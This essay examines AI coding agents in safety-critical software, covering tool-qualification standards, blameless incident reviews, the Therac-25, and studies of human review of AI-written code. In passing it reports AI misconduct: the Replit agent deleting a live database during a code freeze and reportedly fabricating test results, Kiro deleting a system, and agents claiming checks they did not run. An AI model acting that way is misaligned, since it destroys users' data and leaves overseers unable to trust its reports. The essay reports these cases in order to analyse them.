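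The medical device standard, IEC 62304, has no comparable classification of tools, but it does have rules on "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. SOUP is either off-the-shelf software that was not developed for the device, such as an open-source library, or earlier software without adequate development records. For all but the least critical devices, a manufacturer that uses SOUP must specify what it needs the software to do and check any published list of known bugs.

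Code that an agent writes for a device should probably be treated as the manufacturer's own. It then has to go through the full process, which for a device that could kill someone includes a detailed design and the verification of each unit. I don't think the code fits the category of SOUP (software of unknown provenance), even though nobody knows exactly where the model got it from. The agent wrote it for this particular device, so it isn't off-the-shelf software, and no supplier publishes a bug list for it. SOUP matters more when an agent adds an open-source library to finish its task. The manufacturer then has SOUP in its device, and may not know it unless somebody reads the list of dependencies.

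### Why a language model is hard to qualify

If independent checking is expensive, a manufacturer might prefer to qualify the agent and check less. This is difficult, partly because a model can give different answers to the same request. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that AI output is probabilistic and doesn't really fit a qualification process built on predictability. The slides also raise the questions of how a manufacturer could know what the model learned from, how often it gives false positives and false negatives, and whether anyone can explain its decisions.

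An operator can set a model up to give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. The harder problem is that prompts vary, and a small change in wording or in the surrounding code can lead to a different program. An ordinary code generator accepts a limited set of inputs, such as diagrams drawn to fixed rules, so its maker can test each kind of block. An agent's maker can't test every kind of input this way, because developers can type anything.

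The remaining way to qualify the tool is statistical testing. If a tool completes *n* tasks without an error, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that an agent reverses a safety limit in fewer than one of every 100,000 changes, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 consecutive changes without that mistake, all similar to the real work. If an expert needed 15 minutes to check each change, checking them all would take one person roughly 40 working years.

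When a tool maker releases a new model, the tool changes. Under the FAA's circular, a change to a qualified tool calls for an impact analysis, and for some tools the manufacturer has to verify or qualify the tool again. This is already a problem for conventional software that changes quickly. ESBMC is a program that searches other programs for errors mathematically. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of its development, calls the tension between rapid development and DO-330 acute, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need qualifying again. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker rely on a tool's record of successful use, but only for the version that has that record.

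A manufacturer could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers and never updating it, but it would miss later improvements and still have the other problems. For the most critical uses, the two qualification methods that ISO 26262 recommends most strongly, out of four, are validating the tool and using a tool developed to a safety standard. itemis' *Tool qualification* lists the other two as confidence from use and an evaluation of the tool's development process. Both methods that examine development are a poor fit for language models, because nobody develops one by writing down what it should do in each case and then tracing its billions of parameters back to those statements.

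### Qualifying the checker

A more promising approach is to leave the agent unqualified and qualify the tool that checks its work. In aviation this is also much cheaper, because a tool that can only miss errors falls under TQL-4 or TQL-5. DO-330 explains in its appendices how to use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

The heating firm could do this by automating the comparison the agent never ran between the old and new frost code. A small program that runs both versions at every temperature from -20 °C to 30 °C is simple enough to test completely, and it doesn't change when the agent does.

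Other checkers are stricter but narrower. MISRA C and MISRA C++ are sets of coding rules, widely used in cars, that forbid risky uses of those languages. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition, and checked the compiled output against a complete set of the rules. As the title suggests, the intervention cut violations sharply. But the rules allow the reversed comparison, because they govern how code is written and don't specify what a boiler should do.

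A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification goes further, because it covers every possible input. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a product that combines AI-written code with such proofs. If the specification states that the boiler must be on below 5 °C, the agent's version can't be proved correct. If the manufacturer wants to rely on the proof tool alone, the tool needs its own qualification.

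It also matters who runs the checker. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for automotive software in which developers can run the same rule checks as the agent, on any code and at any time, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check." An agent may report a clean result without having run the check, and a developer who can only read the report cannot tell whether it did.

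Some programmers outside these industries have adopted a similar approach without the formal requirements. In July, Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, said that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced and relied instead on a "gauntlet" of tests, quality metrics and other constraints. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) questioned how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but conceded that reading code had never been foolproof either. He adds that Martin has since backed away from that setup.

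The safety engineer would ask where the gauntlet's tests come from. One of Martin's constraints is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the code and checks that at least one test fails each time. In the heating agent's code, the tool would at some point flip the reversed comparison, which would correct it. The agent's tests would then fail, and the tool would count this as a sign that the tests were good. Mutation testing measures how closely tests follow the code, even when the code is wrong.

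### What regulators and standards bodies said in 2025 and 2026

Most official work on AI and safety concerns AI that runs inside a product, such as a system that advises a pilot. Fewer official statements address AI that only helps write the code, and most of them fit the existing rule.

The clearest statement of this view comes from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. It wrote that an organization that relies on unverified outputs in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers AI tools in general and doesn't mention code, but the principle is the same as in DO-178C. The longer draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June is about AI in aviation systems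 rather than AI tools, and it extends to operations in which the human user may not be present.

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety, which JDA Solutions' *TC process merits faster processing* quotes, puts responsibility for meeting requirements on "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself". That sentence was also written with AI in aircraft in mind. Holding the system designer responsible would make just as much sense when the AI is a coding agent, but it would be a stretch to hold the maker of a general-purpose agent responsible as the "AI developer" if that maker never agreed to work on aircraft.

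For industrial systems, a 2024 ISO and IEC technical report covers AI even when it is used only during development. India has adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It separates AI that can make decisions about the safety function automatically from AI that can't, then sorts the technology by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. Class I technology fits them, class II needs extra measures, and class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models usually fall in class II or III. The report also notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

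Its successor, ISO/IEC 22440, is still a draft, so manufacturers can't rely on it yet. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the part with guidance will cover using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. Voting on a committee draft of another part, which contains examples, closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026) reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could become the first international guidance to deal with the problem directly.

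MISRA relaxes some of its coding rules, such as bans on names that people might confuse, for code that a traditional generator writes and no human reads or edits. In 2025 it moved these exceptions out of the main C guidelines into a separate document, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*. Parasoft, which sells tools that check the rules, reads the 2025 edition as meaning that developers should treat AI-generated code like human-written code and enforce full compliance. That seems right to me, because people do read and edit an agent's code, and a language model doesn't produce the same fixed patterns as a generator.

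*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page in NASA's software handbook, recommends limiting AI to uses that aren't safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. It calls for human oversight and independent verification. Most of the page is about AI systems, but it also refers projects to NASA's existing requirement on automatically generated source code.

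Engineers take a similar view. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, expects large efficiency gains from language models but warns that they remain prone to errors and that their output may not meet the quality requirements for safety-critical systems. The ELISA slides conclude that until the qualification standard changes, "we need a human in the loop". EASA's conference paper warns that just having a human in the loop is not enough, and that the role must be clear and workable. EASA was writing about people who supervise AI systems in operation, but the warning applies equally to someone who must approve 40 changes in a day.

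### Whether the paperwork becomes a ritual

The usual objection is that people can complete the documents without doing the thinking. In 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Only the year before, its owners and contractors had completed a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the aircraft was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise and missed the hazard.

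AI makes this easier, because an agent can write the paperwork as well as the code. One use the ELISA slides suggest is having a model work out what existing code is meant to do and write the matching requirements, which could save months on an old, undocumented program. If the heating firm did this after the faulty update, the model might read the reversed comparison and write "the boiler shall remain off at or below 5 °C". The requirement, the code and the test would then all agree, every link would be in place, and the file would look better than before, even though the fault remained.

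Defenders of the process can reply that this case breaks its rules, because a requirement should come from the product's purpose and someone who understands heating should review it. A person who read that requirement on its own would be much more likely to notice that it was absurd than a person looking for one character in a diff. An auditor can also use the firm's records to tell when the process has become only a formality. If the file lists the same agent as the author of the code, the tests and the requirement, the auditor can see the problem without understanding boilers, but could not see it from two approvals on a pull request.

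I find this reply convincing for aircraft, where a regulator can demand the file and refuse to certify the product, but less so for a firm that audits itself. Nobody outside the heating firm would normally see the file until a court ordered the firm to produce it, and a firm under pressure to release can fill in an independence column as carelessly as it can click "approve".

The other serious objection is cost. Suppose that writing code takes up 20% of the budget for a piece of flight software, and that requirements, reviews and tests take most of the rest. An agent that wrote all the code for free would save at most 20%, and less if its code took longer to check. Martin did not read his agents' code because he could not otherwise benefit from their productivity, and a carmaker with TCL1 tools deliberately gives up much of that benefit. People who fly or drive will probably be glad of that,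 but a firm that makes a school website has no reason to give up as much.

The standards deal with this by scaling the work to the harm, and a firm outside these industries can do the same. The heating firm needs a written frost rule and a test by someone who hasn't seen the agent's code, which together might take two hours. It doesn't need to meet 71 objectives for the color of its app's buttons. If it skips the rule and the test, this view puts the failure first on whoever decided that the agent's own tests were enough, and second on the two approvers. A regulated industry would have a record of who made that decision and when. The family's claim for compensation would be much the same either way, except that a breach of mandatory safety rules can help to prove that a product was defective.

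## The view that incident reviews should look for causes before culprits

After the pipes burst, many engineers who run large online services would advise the heating firm to ask first how a reversed comparison got past a developer, two approvers and a set of tests, rather than finding out who approved the change and disciplining them. They would also have the firm promise not to punish those people for honest answers. The firm needs to know what the approvers did, and it probably won't find out while they fear for their jobs.

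### Why these reviews leave out blame

Such a review usually takes the form of a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping online services running, defines this as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to fix it, its causes and the steps to prevent a repeat. Google's teams agree in advance on what calls for one, typically any loss of data, an outage above a set threshold, or a failure of monitoring to raise the alarm. Senior engineers check the draft, partly to see whether it traces the causes far enough back, and the team then shares it with anyone who might learn from it.

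In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. They still have to describe what people did, which Google admits makes these documents hard to write. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* also tells engineers to talk openly about mistakes and look for the reasons behind them.

The main argument is that fear of punishment keeps reviewers from learning what happened. An approver who expects to be fired for admitting "I only looked at the tests" will probably claim to have read the change carefully. The firm would then conclude that two careful readings weren't enough and add a third approver, when in fact nobody had read the change. Google also argues that it is easier to fix systems than people. It credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures, and a company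 that takes reviews this seriously probably takes other precautions that could also have reduced them.

Google traces the practice of looking for causes before culprits to healthcare and aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided there was no accident or crime. The authorities give up some punishments and in return learn about near misses they would otherwise not hear about.

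"Just culture" is a broader idea about how an organization should treat people after something goes wrong. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote a 2007 book with that title, describes a Swedish nurse whom the courts convicted after a baby died of a drug overdose. She had volunteered that she might have mixed the drug wrongly. Other nurses could easily conclude from her case that it is safer to say nothing.

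Dekker accepts that people should sometimes answer for what they do. Many organizations try to forgive honest mistakes and punish reckless ones, but he points out that somebody has to decide which is which, often already knowing how badly things turned out, so it matters a great deal who decides. He would rather ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it. By that standard, the heating firm's review would fail if it produced a better test but nobody contacted the family.

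John Allspaw brought the two ideas together for software engineers in "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture", a 2012 blog post for the online marketplace Etsy.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the classic investigation of a software failure. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A normal single dose is around 200 rads. One patient in Tyler, Texas, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

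The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times stronger, which the machine passes through a metal target and a filter before it reaches the patient. In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron, and quickly pressed return through the other fields. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. If an operator finished a correction within that time, part of the program did not detect it, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target or filter in place. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose lower than prescribed, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she often had to, and the machine fired again.

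Leveson and Turner attribute the Therac-25 accidents to several contributing factors, not just the operator's typing or the programmer's bug. They call a verdict of human error "not very helpful or meaningful", because almost every cause of an accident is somebody's error, and they consider a verdict of software error nearly as useless. AECL, the manufacturer, had no procedure for following up accident reports. It had removed hardware interlocks, the physical safety devices that older machines used to block a dangerous beam, and relied on software. Its software engineering was apparently poor, with one programmer and very little documentation. Its risk estimates were unrealistic, and the first safety analysis left out software errors.

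The best evidence for looking for causes before culprits is the Therac-20, an earlier machine with the same bug that proved fatal in the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began practicing on a Therac-20, because beginners make many typing mistakes and correct them in odd ways. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

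AECL also kept stopping at the first plausible cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it suspected a faulty switch, though it could never make the switch fail. It then told hospitals that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed strange burns, the hospital ruled out the machine partly because of that claim.

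The bug came to light because the operator in Tyler helped the hospital's physicist reproduce it. After the first accident there, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, couldn't reproduce the fault and suggested an electric shock as the cause. Three weeks later the fault recurred with a second patient, who also died. The physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much trial and error, they found that the fault depended on how quickly she corrected an entry. AECL couldn't reproduce it until Hager told its engineer to type faster. If the hospital had treated the operator as a suspect, she would have had good reason to say less.

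However, the history doesn't entirely support leaving out blame. Leveson and Turner got some of their best material from lawsuits, though they complain that fear of liability makes companies hide the details of engineering mistakes. Much of what they know about the second Tyler accident comes from the operator's deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial). But the parties to one suit settled before the lawyers could question the programmer, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about his background.

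In *The Therac-25*, a look back 30 years after the accidents, Leveson reported that many engineers still put great confidence in software, and that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

### When one of the authors is a model

A promise not to punish anyone helps when an incident review questions people, but it makes no difference to a model's answers because a model has no job to lose. A model's answers are unreliable for other reasons.

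In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. When the customer asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Incident Database records that the agent had also reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. A review that accepted the agent's account would have listed panic as the cause and treated the data as lost.

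When a model is asked afterwards to explain what it did, it produces a plausible answer from the text of the session, which investigators can read themselves. It might write "I panicked" because a person might say that in the same situation. Researchers at Anthropic tested a related problem in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Human witnesses also misremember and make excuses, but they know things that aren't in any log, such as that a manager wanted the change by lunchtime. Investigators should therefore interview the developer and the approvers, and treat the model's explanation as a lead to check.

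The investigators can partly make up for the lost testimony by experiment. If the firm has kept the material, they first collect everything the agent worked from: the request, any standing instructions, the files it opened, the exact version of the model with its settings, and the codebase as it was that morning. They then read the session to find the first wrong step. In the heating case, that might be the line "keep the boiler off at 5 °C or below" in the agent's plan. Everything after that line, including the tests, would be consistent with it.

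Next, they rerun the task many times from the same starting point. Suppose the agent reverses the comparison in 30 of 200 runs. The true rate is then probably between 10% and 20%, so something in the request, the old code or the model makes the misreading likely. The investigators can find out which by changing one thing at a time. If they add the frost rule in plain words and the agent fails in only 2 of 200 runs, the missing rule was a large part of the cause. If they keep the original request, switch to another company's model and still get failures in 28 of 200 runs, replacing the agent won't help much.

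The result is also useful if the agent gets the comparison right in all 200 runs. The error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so a firm that makes 1,000 similar changes a year could see up to 15 more such mistakes. Better instructions probably won't prevent an error that rare, so the firm should spend its money on checking.

Nobody can rerun the task with a human author, because a developer who has seen photos of the burst pipes can't write the code again as if nothing had happened. Reruns with an agent test a different author if the tool maker has since changed or retired the model. They show how often the agent makes the mistake and under what conditions, but they don't explain what happens inside the model or why two people approved the result.

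Investigators may also use a model to find the cause, and the model may again give a plausible but false explanation. In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The debugging company Undo ran the survey and has an interest in alarming results, so the figure may be inflated.

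### The heating firm's review

Here is how the firm's review might turn out, with some invented findings.

| What the reviewers learn | How they learn it | What the firm changes |
|---|---|---|
| The old code contained the right comparison, but nobody had written the frost rule down in words | Reading the session and the old code | Each safety function gets a written rule, which requests to the agent must include |
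| The agent reverses the comparison in 30 of 200 runs | Rerunning the task | The firm reports the pattern to the tool maker |
| One approver looked only at the tests, and the other relied on the first | Interviews | One approver starts from the rule and tests the program below 5 °C |
| Each approver had 40 changes to review that day | Interviews and the list of pull requests | Safety functions get a separate queue with no daily target |
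| In November, 300 controllers sent back readings below 5 °C while their boilers were off | The firm's own temperature data | An automatic alarm for that combination |
| Nothing except this one comparison protected the pipes | The controller's design | A separate mechanical thermostat in the next model |

The November readings may be the most important finding, and they have nothing to do with AI. The family's pipes burst in December, so an alarm would have given the firm several weeks to send a correction. AECL missed similar warnings. The physicist at the hospital where the first overdose happened phoned to ask whether the machine could fire without spreading its beam. AECL's engineers told him it was impossible and didn't investigate.

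The first approver's admission changes what the firm should do. If both approvers had claimed to have read the change closely, the firm might have decided the mistake was too subtle for human reviewers and bought a second AI tool to look for similar ones.

### What went wrong at Replit, Amazon and Moonwell

People often say "AI broke it" about several different kinds of failure. When an agent deletes a database, there may be no defective code, because the harm comes from a command that the agent ran with permissions somebody had given it. A defect such as the reversed comparison does no harm until the program reaches it, so reviewers and tests have a chance to catch it first. Code review does little against a destructive command, so the firm needs to limit what the agent can access and keep good backups.

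In Replit's case, the agent ran a destructive command. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent, had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change. But according to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't blame the customer. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", as SFist (2025) reported, and offered a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and improved its tools for undoing changes. The agent could ignore an instruction such as the freeze, but a separate database is a barrier, like the Therac-20's protective circuits.

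Amazon explained a similar event differently. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business AWS what they are spending, went down in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, had deleted and recreated a system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called the cause "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer overly broad access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Afterwards, it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

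Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, and its fix deals with them. But it doesn't explain why Kiro responded to the task by deleting the system. Rerunning the task could show whether Kiro does this once in 1,000 runs or once in five. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. One stopped customers from checking out for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back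 months, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have. Each part of this account may be accurate, but "unrelated to AI" is an odd description when the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. Blameless reviewers would list the outdated wiki page, the tool's inference, the engineer's trust in it and the missing limits on how far an error could spread as causes.

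Accounts also differ on what Amazon changed. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day reset for about 335 critical systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automatic reliability checks. The accounts are consistent if the extra approvals depended on how critical a system was, whether or not anyone had used AI. That would also be the better rule, because requiring senior approval only for AI-assisted work gives junior engineers a reason not to mention using AI.

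Moonwell's loss came from a defect in code that a model had helped to write. Moonwell is a lending service that runs on blockchains, and its users borrow against cryptocurrency they deposit as security. If the security becomes worth too little, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the security. One accepted currency, cbETH, trades at about 1.12 times the price of ether, another cryptocurrency. To price cbETH in dollars, the program had to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ether, but the new code omitted this step. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell's system began to value cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

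Liquidators, the traders who repay such loans, took 1,096 cbETH, then worth roughly $2.4 million. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, this left Moonwell with $1.78 million in debt not covered by collateral. One of Moonwell's main contributors had submitted the faulty pull request, with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Monitoring detected the wrong price, and Moonwell quickly capped new borrowing. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days. Nobody could bypass them, so the liquidations continued.

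Some commentators blamed the AI, and others pointed to the contributor's output of over 1,000 code changes in the past week. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy argued that automated tests catch this kind of error whether a person or a model wrote the code, and that Moonwell had no test for whether a price was sensible. Moonwell had suffered two other pricing failures in the previous six months, neither of which Protos linked to AI. Moonwell's post-mortem described a misconfiguration, and a later proposal would compensate the 181 affected borrowers from its treasury and future fees, according to The Cryptonomist (2026).

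Rekt's *Moonwell* raised the question of who has really signed off when people approve AI-written code without understanding it. A review would also need to find out how often the model makes this mistake, so Moonwell would have to give the model the original task many more times.

Large failures also happen without any known involvement of AI. Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November 2026, and the next day the FAA stopped every departing flight in the United States for more than four hours. According to Roda's *When nobody checks the work*, nobody has linked either outage to AI. Microsoft's early explanation was that a network change had exposed a fault left over from an earlier upgrade. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing a router when it began flooding the others, and the backup communications ran on the same network. Officials did not connect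 the outage to the new AI planning system that the FAA had expanded nationwide three days earlier, though anyone looking for a culprit would have started there.

### Whom a blameless review can protect

The obvious objection is that the people who designed a system may find it convenient to write "the system failed." Somebody decided that the heating firm would accept tests from the agent that wrote the code, and somebody set the pace of 40 reviews a day. If the incident reviewers work for a manager who made one of these decisions, they may call it "a gap in our process" and leave out who made it. If the Financial Times is right, the line deleted from Amazon's document shows how a factor can be removed before the discussion starts.

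The tool maker is even easier to leave out of the review. It doesn't take part, and the firm can't make it hand over data on how often its agent fails in this way. The review will therefore mostly contain things the firm can do itself, and the tool maker may never hear about the case. In the Kiro case, Amazon had made the tool, employed the engineer and written the public explanation. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* compared that explanation to "firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning". Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though there is no evidence that the cuts contributed to the outage.

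Amazon's verdict of "user error" isn't blameless and reads more like an example of the moral crumple zone. A blameless review should protect a manager from accusations of bad faith, but it still has to examine the manager's decision. Google expects reviewers to ask whether they have traced the cause deeply enough. A reviewer who did that at the heating firm would fairly quickly reach the pace of code reviews, but might not dare to write it down.

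Defenders of blameless reviews usually reply that learning and punishment need separate procedures. Reviewers find out what happened, and an employer, a regulator or a court decides who should pay or lose their job. Aviation works roughly like this. Under international rules, accident investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, and American law prevents lawyers in a damages suit from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board. Victims can still sue and use other evidence.

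Software firms have no equivalent of that board, so the heating firm investigates itself. Under the EU's product liability directive, the family could ask a judge to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which would plainly include the postmortem. The firm's lawyers might therefore tell the engineers to write as little as possible.

The family doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a sentence in an honest review such as "we accepted tests written by the agent" hardly matters to their claim. The shopkeeper has to prove negligence, and that sentence is most of his case. A negligence rule therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to keep its reviews vague.

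### Reports that the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report some failures since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). This duty also covers products that were already on the market. The Act's main security requirements do not apply until December 2027.

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The reports go through a single platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem.

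- Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification, with general information about the problem and any measures it has taken.
- The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

If the heating firm learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that hackers were using a flaw in its controllers to switch off boilers, it would have to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Three days is not long enough for interviews and 200 reruns, so only the final report could draw on a proper review. For a severe incident, that report must include the likely root cause. It doesn't have to state whether a person or a model wrote the code, so the authorities won't learn from these reports how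 often AI-written code is involved unless manufacturers volunteer that information.

The Act also provides that merely sending a notification doesn't increase a manufacturer's liability, though this doesn't excuse the defect. It is a more limited version of the protection that NASA offers pilots in exchange for reports.

The heating firm probably doesn't have to report the reversed comparison under the Act, since the Act is about security and no attacker was involved. A lawyer could argue that losing frost protection is a severe incident, because the definition covers a product's ability to protect the availability of important functions, but that seems a stretch for an ordinary bug. Other firms that use the same agent would then hear about the burst pipes only if the heating firm published its review or the tool maker passed on the warning.

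## Whether human reviewers catch the defects AI writes

One of the heating firm's approvers looked only at the tests, and the other relied on the first. Blaming them for the burst pipes is fair only if a competent approver who read the change properly would have found the reversed comparison. People who want approvers to answer for defects usually assume this. If careful readers often miss such mistakes, Elish's objection becomes much stronger, and there is more reason to blame whoever made approvals the firm's main safeguard.

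### What review caught before AI

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections, in which a trained moderator took a small team through the code with a checklist, and the code couldn't move on until somebody had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Teams gradually gave up the meetings for speed, and a modern code reviewer usually reads a diff alone and answers within a day.

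*Where Accountability Lives* collects several studies of this lighter kind of review. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% concerned defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that about 15% of comments pointed out possible defects and at least 50% gave feedback on maintainability. These percentages don't show what share of defects reviewers catch, because 14 comments about defects could come from code with 15 defects or 150.

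McIntosh and colleagues found that in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, components whose changes got little participation from reviewers, including approvals without discussion, had more defects after release. Those components may also have been messier to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that better reviews would have helped.

### Experiments with planted defects

Researchers plant defects in code so that they know the total and can measure what share people catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 79% of the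 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the required minimum, but often in the wrong way. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't recognize what it meant.

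Participants resolved 8% of the defects on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. If two approvers worked independently at those rates, both would miss the hard defect 85% of the time and the easy one 6% of the time. So how fair it is to blame an approver depends heavily on the defect. The heating mistake looks like one of the easier ones, because one question about 3 °C exposes it. But participants could reopen a written list of requirements at any time, whereas nobody at the heating firm had written the frost rule down.

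The 39% does not predict how professional teams would do, because the tasks were short, participants were between 19 and 35, and only seven rated themselves as advanced programmers. Those seven resolved 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Participants also worked with the agent throughout, which should make mistakes easier to spot than they are for a colleague who sees only the finished change. Defects were also far more common than in most real work, which probably made people more suspicious than usual.

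Reviewers may catch fewer defects when an agent is reliable. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after an agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most, but it fits decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

The study also gives a rough idea of how long careful checking takes. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into the repair. At 10.8 minutes each, the 40 changes that each heating approver had to review in a day would still take more than seven hours, and most of those changes were probably longer than one function.

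Reading the agent's tests may not help much either. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in the code of what should be true when it runs. They judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with only 49%, but felt about equally sure of both judgments. Plain English explanations did not help overall. One of the heating agent's tests wrongly asserted that the boiler should be off at 3 °C. If the approvers were no better than these programmers, each one who read that assertion had roughly an even chance of accepting it.

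### Whether a warning label helps

Telling reviewers that AI helped write the code doesn't seem to make them look harder. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code and randomly varied whether the accompanying message said that the author had used AI. The disclosure had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Some probably never noticed the disclosure, since only 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback on the AI-labeled code mentioned AI.

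Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior colleague. Reviewers may therefore judge an agent's mistake less harshly if a senior engineer submits it, though the number of comments didn't depend on the author's seniority.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on those, so the researchers began to require at least one comment. They measured opinions and comments, but not how many bugs the engineers found. Four of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

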